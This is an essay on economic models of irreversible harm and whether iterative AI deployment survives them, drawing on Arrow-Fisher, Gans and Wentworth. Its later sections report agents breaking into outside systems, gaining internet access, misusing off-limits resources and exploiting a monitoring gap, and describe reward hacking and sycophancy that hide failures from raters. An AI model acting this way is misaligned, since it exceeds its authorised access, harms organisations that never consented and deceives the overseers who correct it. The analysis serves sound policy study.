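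Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, in an article about irreversible development of natural land. Take a dam that would flood a valley for good. Building it now earns 1 unit of benefit at once. In the next period it either earns 3 more, with a probability of 60 per cent, or costs 4 because the valley turns out to have been valuable. (The numbers are invented.)

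The expected result in the second period is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2. Building now is therefore worth 1.2 and building later only 0.2, so a planner who expects to learn nothing more should build now. But if biologists will finish studying the valley before the second period, the planner can wait and build only if their findings are favorable. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which makes it the better choice.

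The quasi-option value is the amount that the information adds to the value of waiting, 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a correction for planners who ignore what they are about to learn. If such a planner subtracts 1.6 from the value of building now, the simple comparison gives the right answer. The first-period gain has to exceed 1.6 to justify building at once, whereas any gain would be enough without the biologists. A gain of 2 would still justify building, so irreversibility raises the gain required but doesn't rule building out.

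Waiting has this value only if information arrives. Delay can also cause permanent losses, as Sunstein warned. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of the planet warming while governments postpone action on climate change.

### When only the step itself can teach

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. Other economists had pointed out that sometimes the only way to learn the consequences of development is to develop, which Fisher and Hanemann call *dependent learning*. An oil company, for example, can't be sure how much oil lies under the sea off California until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

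They thought learning requires an irreversible step less often than it seems. Drilling shows how much oil there is, but biologists can find out what it would harm before anyone drills. In AI, O'Brien and colleagues did not need to let the public use filtered models to learn how well the models resist retraining. It is much harder to learn in a laboratory how a teenager will come to depend on a chatbot over several months.

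If learning is dependent, the next question is how large a step it takes. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a trial with $n$ users produces useful information with probability

$$\pi(n) = \left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } n < \kappa$$

and with certainty once $n$ reaches $\kappa$. The exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, so the first users teach the most. If $\kappa$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10 per cent chance of being informative, and one with 2,500 users has a 50 per cent chance. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a trial of this type.

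Detecting rare harms takes much larger trials. If a chatbot contributed to one death for every 100,000 users, a trial with 10,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such death. A trial would need roughly 300,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one, and a single death would seldom be enough to prove that the chatbot was responsible.

### Gans's case for deploying sooner

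The economist Joshua Gans models dependent learning for AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). A planner acting for the whole of society chooses how widely to deploy a system in each of two periods. Full deployment brings a benefit $b$ per period. With probability $\mu$ the system is harmful and also does damage $d > b$ per period. The planner discounts second-period results by a factor $\delta$. If the system is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals that period's deployment as a share of full deployment, so full deployment always reveals whether it is.

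Suppose the planner deploys fully and can withdraw the system if it proves harmful. The first period is worth $b - \mu d$ on average. In the second, the planner keeps the system only if it is safe, so the total is

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

If nobody can withdraw the system, the planner faces the same average result in both periods:

$$(1+\delta)(b-\mu d)$$

The difference between the two, $\delta\mu(d-b)$, is the expected loss from irreversibility. It equals the chance that the system is harmful times the discounted net loss from being stuck with it.

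Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. The discount factor is 0.9. Full deployment loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If the planner can withdraw a harmful system, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so full deployment is worth 0.43 in total. The system is worth deploying despite the expected first-period loss because the planner learns whether to keep it. If withdrawal is impossible, full deployment is worth 1.9 × −0.2 = −0.38. Irreversibility therefore lowers the value of full deployment by 0.81, enough to make it a bad decision.

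The planner can also deploy partially. If a share $x$ of full deployment is permanent, and the planner deploys everywhere in the second period unless harm has appeared, the total is

$$x(b-\mu d) + \delta\left[(b-\mu d) + \mu(d-b)\,x(1-x)\right]$$

The term $x(1-x)$ represents the value of learning. A larger first step makes the planner more likely to discover the harm, but leaves less of society for the discovery to protect. The expression is largest at

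$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-\mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)}$$

If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the first step is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 0.69. It is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full deployment and 0.18 for waiting one period and then deploying fully.

The table gives the best first step for several chances of harm, with the same benefit, damage and discount factor. The value of each step is in brackets.

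| Chance of harm | If the planner can withdraw the system | If deployment is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full (1.41) | Full (1.14) |
| 20% | Full (0.92) | 69% of full (0.43) |
| 27% | Full (0.58) | 45% of full (0.07) |
| 30% | Full (0.43) | None (0) |
| 40% | None (0) | None (0) |

A planner who can't learn from deployment deploys fully if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent and not at all if it is higher. If the planner can learn from deployment but can't reverse it, they are more cautious at a 20 per cent chance of harm, but bolder at 27 per cent, where they try the system on a limited scale. Gans reached both conclusions in general terms.

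Several formulas in the 2024 draft don't follow from its own payoffs, so every figure here comes directly from the payoffs. For a system that can be withdrawn, the draft's formula recommends full deployment in this example as long as the chance of harm is below 61 per cent. The correct limit is 39 per cent, and full deployment would lose 0.55 if the chance of harm were 50 per cent. When the chance of harm is 20 per cent, the draft puts the best permanent first step at 94 per cent, but the correct figure is 69 per cent. The draft also sets the limit on the chance of harm for any permanent step at 33 per cent instead of 29. The main conclusions still hold after these corrections, and the abstract of Gans (2025), published in *Economic Policy*, repeats those conclusions.

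### When part of the harm remains

In Gans's model, withdrawal either ends the damage completely or is impossible. Most of the harms that outlast a fix fall somewhere between the two. The extension that follows is the author's own and doesn't appear in Gans's paper. It assumes that after withdrawal the benefit stops but a share $r$ of the damage continues into the second period. Full deployment is then worth

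$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b - \delta\mu r d$$

With a 30 per cent chance of harm and the other numbers as before, this is 0.43 − 1.08$r$. Full deployment to learn is therefore worthwhile only if $r$ is below about 0.4. If withdrawal stops half the damage ($r = 0.5$), deployment loses 0.11 on average, even though the planner learns everything and responds correctly.

If $r$ is above 0.75, the planner shouldn't even withdraw the harmful system, because withdrawal would give up a benefit of 1 to prevent less than 1 in damage. This can happen with open weights, if taking down the official copy inconveniences ordinary users while people who misuse the model keep their copies.

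The limit of 0.4 depends on the other numbers:

- If the chance of harm is 35 per cent instead of 30, the limit falls to about 0.15.
- If the planner can choose a smaller first step, and the lasting damage shrinks in proportion, the limit rises to about 0.48.
- If both the benefit of a safe system and the lasting damage of a harmful one continue for ever, it rises to about 0.56, because the initial loss is spread over a longer future.

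The limit also assumes that everything the planner learns still applies in the second period. But a developer uses lessons from one system to build a stronger one, and some may not carry over. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this loss by shrinking safety knowledge by a fixed proportion for each unit gain in capability. In one setting, half the knowledge survives each unit. As a rough equivalent, suppose the lesson has an even chance of applying to the next system, and the planner abandons the project if it doesn't. The second-period gain then halves to 0.315, and full deployment is worthwhile only if $r$ is below about 0.11, which makes lasting harm much harder to justify.

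A small trial can be worthwhile even if its damage is entirely permanent. Suppose deploying to 5 per cent of users is enough to reveal any harm with certainty. The planner then loses only 0.01 on average in the first period. In the second, the planner gains 0.7 from the chance that the system is safe and loses 0.06 to continuing damage among the first users. After discounting, the trial is worth about 0.57, more than full deployment of a system that can be withdrawn completely. The number of people who must be exposed to learn whether a system is harmful can therefore matter more than whether the harm is permanent.

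In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also argues for running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing development. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar result for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. If the company can learn enough about its own needs from a limited pilot, the pilot is better than either adopting immediately or waiting. But a company that adopts AI suffers much of the harm from its own mistake, while a chatbot developer's mistake harms the chatbot's first users.

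### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the opposite assumption about learning. In their model a new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and society gradually finds out which as time passes, however many industries use the technology. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back. While no disaster has happened, society's estimate $\mu$ of the chance that one is coming falls according to

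$$\frac{\mu(t)}{1-\mu(t)} = \frac{\mu(0)}{1-\mu(0)}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In their example the chance starts at 20 per cent and $\lambda$ is 5 per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster the estimate has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up later. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

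In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should take longer to spread. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a mistake worse. Faster growth also reduces the loss from a short delay, since most of the benefit lies further in the future. Under their adoption rule, the safest industries would start earlier with the faster technology, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous would wait longer.

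These periods are illustrations, not forecasts. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so it would initially bring no gain even if everyone knew it was safe. Experiments in a few industries might shorten the wait, but Acemoglu and Lensman leave them to future work.

Gans calls learning of this kind *lab learning* because it doesn't require deployment. The two kinds can be compared in the earlier example, with a 30 per cent chance of harm. Suppose the planner keeps the system in a laboratory for one period, and tests there would catch a harmful system with probability $\lambda$ (here a chance per period, not a yearly rate). If the tests find nothing, the planner deploys fully in the second period. The value of waiting is

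$$\delta\left[(1-\mu)b - \mu(1-\lambda)(d-b)\right] = 0.9\left[0.7 - 0.9(1-\lambda)\right]$$

Laboratory tests that catch about three in four harmful systems are as good a way to learn as full deployment that can be completely withdrawn. If a fifth of the damage would remain after withdrawal, tests that catch half are good enough. The more damage would remain, the less reliable tests need to be to beat deployment.

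Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a system behaves the same way in use, and badly when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour in response. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, says that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms while it lasts.

An AI agent can sometimes learn to avoid a mistake without making it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, yet a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper designs an agent that asks a human mentor for guidance and gradually needs less of it. This works only if the mentor already knows which actions to avoid.

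*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, but can never reduce the scale it has reached. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The paper shows that the regulator can guarantee the public the best result, whatever the company knows and however much it discounts the harm, by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does no damage by doing so, since it can still stop if bad news arrives. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later.

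The cap is only as good as the regulator's information, and it can't recall a technology that has already spread too far. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports releasing AI in steps, provided someone other than the developer controls the size of each step.

### What the models leave out

Gans's planner adds up everyone's gains and losses and acts on the total. Developers receive much of the benefit but pay for only part of the damage, so they may have no reason to act on what they learn. Suppose a developer in the example collects the whole benefit of 1 but pays for a fifth of the damage, or 0.8. Even after learning for certain that the system was harmful, it would earn 0.2 per period by keeping it on sale, while society as a whole lost 3.

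Guerreiro and colleagues found that making developers pay for the harm they cause fails if the developers are too optimistic, because they then expect to pay less than they will owe. They propose that a regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely. Their model assumes that a withdrawn system does no further harm, so it would need to be changed to cover trials that can cause lasting losses.

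Even an impartial planner can approve a deployment in which a few people lose everything. A value of 0.43 might combine small gains for millions of people with the death of one. If that person had lost only money, the people who gained could compensate them. Nobody can compensate Bowen Wan, though her parents would receive a payment if they won their case.

Using the models also requires a price for each loss. Governments put prices on deaths, and the US Department of Transportation values each one prevented at more than $13 million. That figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It is useful for deciding whether to build a safer road, but it is a poor guide to what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. There is no comparable figure for a stolen genome or for a population that has learned to live with surveillance. Sunstein points out that a unique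 thing isn't infinitely valuable, but that doesn't establish its price.

The value placed on a loss can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The OECD describes a study in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value justified conserving more tropical forest, but the value placed on the forest, including its benefits to the rest of the world, affected the answer much more. In the AI example, raising the damage estimate from 4 to 5 would lower the limit on $r$ from 0.4 to about 0.1.

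Finally, the models assume that deployment doesn't change how well people decide afterwards. In practice, deployment can give users a reason to resist a system's withdrawal, as it did with GPT-4o, or give police a reason to keep a biased search tool. It can also fill the public record with unreliable text, which makes harm harder to detect. Gans sets aside the possibility that AI will concentrate power, and doubts that learning about the technology could guide policy on that risk.

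To include part of this effect in the example, suppose there is only some chance that anyone withdraws the system once people know it is harmful. With no lasting harm after withdrawal, full deployment is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 47 per cent. At 50 per cent, deployment is worth 0.025, and a residual share of 5 per cent is enough to make it a mistake.

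## Whether irreversible harms defeat the case for iterative deployment

In those calculations, discovering that a system is harmful is worth little if nobody then withdraws it. OpenAI's case for releasing weak systems first depends on the same ability to act on bad news. It needs four premises:

1. The failures of early systems are small.
2. People notice the failures and understand what caused them.
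3. Developers and society correct the causes before much stronger systems arrive.
4. The failures leave people as able to make corrections as they were before.

If all four are true, each release leaves people better prepared for the next.

A permanent loss doesn't falsify the first three premises. If Bowen Wan's parents are right that ChatGPT contributed to her death, the failure was still small by OpenAI's standard, her messages recorded what went wrong, and OpenAI could still change every later model. Her death may be too great a harm to accept for the sake of learning, but it doesn't stop anyone from learning. Copying a model's weights may hurt nobody on the day it happens, but it weakens the argument more, because the developer can never withdraw that model again. The severity of a harm is therefore a poor guide to how much it weakens the argument.

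### When small losses add up

The first premise is about individual failures. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that small failures may together cause a large harm. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers on existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a decline from which humanity can't recover) instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

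She bases this on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold a small push can change the whole system. She imagines a 2040 in which fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society could probably survive any one of these, but each makes the others harder to handle.

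Losses add up in this way only if they last. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year's releases do one unit of damage, of which 5 per cent is permanent and the rest heals by half each year. The accumulated temporary damage never exceeds 1.9 units, and the permanent damage takes 38 years to reach that level. If a quarter of the damage is permanent, it catches up with the temporary damage in six years. Recovery can therefore limit how much damage accumulates for a long time, unless the permanent share is large or the yearly damage grows as systems become more powerful.

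Kasirzadeh allows for recoveries and doesn't estimate where the thresholds lie, so she shows how the first premise could be false without showing that it is. The permanent losses would also have to interact. A death and a leaked medical record are both permanent, but together they don't weaken a bank or a parliament. Surveillance, false information and distrust of officials could plausibly reinforce one another, though surveys so far give no clear sign that AI has lowered trust overall.

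If harms accumulate, it is better to release systems slowly and keep a running total of the harm than to hold them back and release them all at once later, which would cause the same damage with less time to recover between shocks. Officials fail to keep that total when they compare each open model only with what is already available.

Harm could also build up as one person uses a chatbot. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps offering them, until other views become hard to consider. Testers who check one answer at a time would find nothing wrong, a blind spot that Li and colleagues call *trajectory neglect*.

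This casts doubt on the second premise as well. A company can save a dangerous answer and give it to a team to fix, but a slow change in a person leaves no such record. It is also hard to tell whether the assistant isolated the person or an isolated person turned to the assistant. Averages can also hide differences between people. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

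Li and colleagues use the comparison to suggest what researchers should measure, not to prove that chatbots cause this harm. They also cite evidence that AI companions can briefly relieve loneliness. They recommend studying people's use over time, which is possible only if people are using the systems, so their argument supports monitoring deployments more closely rather than avoiding them.

### Losses that weaken correction

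To correct a harmful technology, people need a system that someone can still change, reliable evidence of what it does, institutions that others will listen to, and laws that legislators can amend. Early failures can do lasting damage to all of these. A developer can't change copies of a model's weights that strangers hold. Invented citations make evidence harder to check. People who have caught a company lying may ignore its later warnings, and a law that shields an industry gives the industry a reason to oppose changing it.

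Such losses also make it harder to correct unrelated mistakes. A government that uses facial recognition to frighten protesters will hear fewer complaints about its other policies. This is the most serious objection to iterative deployment, which is meant to make later releases safer. If early releases weaken society's ability to correct mistakes, they make later ones more dangerous instead.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reply in an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, instead of relying on control over models. In their view, whether a leak of model weights leads to harm depends on how well society has prepared. Their proposals include early warning systems, duties to report accidents,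 and incentives for software makers to use AI for defence.

The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, shows how authorities can respond to a harm without recalling the software involved. Automated trading probably played a part, and the authorities responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is itself dangerous. A policy of secrecy may fail after a single leak. Products built on the same model also share its weaknesses, much as the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let computer worms spread.

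Resilience is a good response to hacking but a poor one to the abuse images that people make with Stable Diffusion 1.5, because there are no defences to strengthen. It also depends on institutions that early failures may weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor seem aware of this, since they list protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy among their first measures.

Their advice on open models is harder to carry out. They group open releases with measures that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. A government can reverse its competition policy, with some difficulty, but it can change course on open releases only for models whose weights nobody has published yet.

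### Failures that nobody notices

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, challenges the second premise in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, so safety researchers should worry mainly about the ways it can fail.

One way iterative deployment can fail is that people hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on his screen. The developers make their programs fail silently, so the executive sees fewer errors while customers are no better off. Wentworth fears that training AI on human ratings has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to position itself in front of a ball so that it looked as if it was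 grasping the ball. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users went wrong in much the same way.

Iterative deployment can also fail because nobody asks the right question. Suppose Wentworth asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his house. The design works, he shares the plans, and the world gets clean power, but he never asked whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. Every test of it as a generator would succeed, and by the time someone discovered the danger, the plans would have spread too widely to be recalled.

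Some harms take a long time to become clear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's brains, an effect that became clear only after decades of wide use. The history is less simple than he suggests, because some of the danger was known early. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts soon warned about the exhaust, but companies kept selling leaded petrol for most of the century. The full harm was hard to see, and the people who saw part of it lacked the power to stop the sales.

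Slow detection does more harm when losses are permanent. If a company takes a year to find a data leak instead of a day, it exposes a year's worth of users, and none of them can make their data private again.

Wentworth puts the chance that this kind of iteration will fail to make artificial general intelligence safe at close to 100 per cent. A commenter on the post objected that he treats success as all or nothing. The commenter argued that training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so its value depends on the balance between the two and on how safe the systems need to be. Wentworth replied that companies will fix easily noticed problems without safety researchers, because customers will complain.

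In his reply, he concedes much of the case for iterative deployment, which is mainly meant to fix problems that people can notice. But a developer that relies on complaints will miss failures that please its users, so it also has to look for them.

### Why an early release can still be right

A permanent loss can be worth accepting. Arrow and Fisher's planner should still flood the valley if the immediate gain is large enough. Delay also has permanent losses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes a 30 November 2026 essay in which Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

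Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, so it has a large financial interest in carrying on. Even so, Amodei combined the argument with a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next flagship model. The harm from waiting depends on the product. Delaying a cancer drug does irreversible harm because patients die in the meantime, while delaying a chatbot by six weeks mostly costs its maker revenue.

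Holding weak systems back could also make the first serious failure larger. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb high enough that the fall might kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse. By the same reasoning, if AI is certain to fail and does more damage as it becomes more powerful, safety measures that postpone the first failure make matters worse. They present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

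The same reasoning does not straightforwardly favour releasing systems early so that they fail while they are weak. Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure only if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say the choice of definition is delicate. A small failure also differs from the climber's fall because AI development continues afterwards, so failing early helps only if people learn from it or decide to stop.

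Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning from earlier failures would be enough. Fallible engineers and regulators have to apply the lessons, and they may not keep up with the technology. Preventing harm also takes more precision than causing it, and a brief lapse is enough for disaster if the system is powerful. The authors admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks one large failure would persuade people to permanently stop building such systems. Their paper therefore supports the claim that later failures are worse, but gives reasons to doubt that earlier ones prevent them.

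Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an early release will kill five people and a failure of a later system would kill 5,000. If every life counts equally, and we ignore the benefits of both systems, the early release is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the later failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. What people learn from the early release could plausibly lower it that much. But if the release weakens people's ability to correct mistakes and raises the chance by 0.1 points, its expected death toll doubles to ten. In either case, the five people who die may never have agreed to take the risk.

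Releasing a system in small stages reduces some irreversible harms much more than others. A chatbot released to one user in a hundred should cause about a hundredth of the deaths that full release would. But staged release does little to contain copied weights, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Developers can also release their safety rules early and improve them with experience. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends this for "if-then commitments" such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He is arguing for early release of risk-management practices, not of AI models. Mature rules could take decades to develop, he thinks, so the realistic alternative to rough commitments is to have hardly any. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

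Karnofsky acknowledges that governments can't iterate so easily. Every change to a law requires another political fight, and an agency's powers are hard to take away. He suggests creating expert institutes that can publish advice but not enforce it, and laws that require outside audits while leaving companies to work out the details.

His approach would strengthen the third and fourth premises if the rules improved along with the models. But companies can loosen rules as easily as they tighten them, and Anthropic loosened its own when it dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Critics should also ask whether each revision made the rules stricter.

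### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the argument. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses and new safeguards meant to stop their agents from breaking into other organisations' systems, but reports of similar incidents continued.

Counting those reports exaggerates how often the failures recurred, because companies disclosed some old incidents late. In September Google disclosed that its model had gained unauthorised access in May. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a fourth case that month, but that doesn't mean the failure happened after the other three. The clearest recurrence was at OpenAI, where a research model gained limited internet access in September because the first round of fixes, made in August, had left a gap.

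OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments, fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

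The incidents support some of the four premises better than others. The known damage was small, and Condon reports that the American government cases did not appear to involve any disclosure of private information.

But the companies often noticed late. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems about a week before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. By October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations and was still checking about 50 petabytes of records, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

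Some evidence suggests that the corrections worked. In Anthropic's own tests in deliberately weakened environments, the share of scenarios in which a model misused off-limits resources fell from 25.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent and then to between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent over successive models, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

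A developer that is slow to discover a model's failures may still be studying them when it trains the next model. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. By Epoch AI's count, a different company usually takes the lead in AI in roughly that time.

The fourth premise held up best. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop the agents because the models ran on computers they controlled, and they could search old records because they had kept them. If strangers had been running copies of the same models, neither company could have done either. Anthropic now helps protect this ability by training sensitive models on isolated computers so that the weights are harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

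Most of these failures happened in tests, training or internal research. They are evidence that developers can learn from mistakes under close control, but much weaker evidence about learning from public release. Much of what the companies learned came from deliberate attacks on their own defences and from outside reviewers, neither of which requires a product launch. But keeping models unreleased didn't protect outsiders, since the agents entered the systems of organisations that hadn't consented.

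### Three possible verdicts

The table sets out what would support each verdict on iterative deployment.

| Verdict | Facts that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The argument fails | Failures recur and grow despite fixes, the worst stay hidden, or early releases leave people less able to correct later ones | OpenAI's first fixes left a gap, and companies noticed many failures late, but they could still pause |
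| The argument holds for every kind of release | Defences catch up with copied models before those do much harm, and lawmakers and companies abandon bad early rules | Software makers can repair flaws, but people still use an image generator from 2022 that can make abuse images |
| The argument holds only for systems that someone can withdraw | Most harm stops when a developer changes or withdraws a system it controls, and continues where others have copies | OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their agents, while Runway could not reach private copies of its model |

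The evidence suggests that the case for iterative deployment holds only for systems that someone can withdraw in practice. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o but gave in to customers who wanted to keep it, and British police chiefs gave in to their forces over a biased search tool. A developer also needs records of what its system did, and enough time to study them before releasing a stronger one.

On this view, the case for iterative deployment can still justify releasing a hosted chatbot that may contribute to some deaths, provided the developer looks for them and acts on what it finds. That doesn't settle whether what the developer learns is worth those deaths. For open weights, the argument supports releasing a hosted version first, but learning from use is little reason to publish the weights, since the developer can apply what it learns only to later models. Publishing may still be right for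 other reasons, such as letting people use a model that no company can withdraw.

This verdict would be too generous if hosted systems damaged institutions in ways that persisted after developers withdrew the systems. Surveillance is the most likely example, because police can stop using a camera system but keep its records and the powers that came with it. The verdict would be too strict if defenders learned to contain copied models reliably. To test that, researchers would have to track the harm people do with a model's weights in the years after its release, and hardly anyone publishes such figures.
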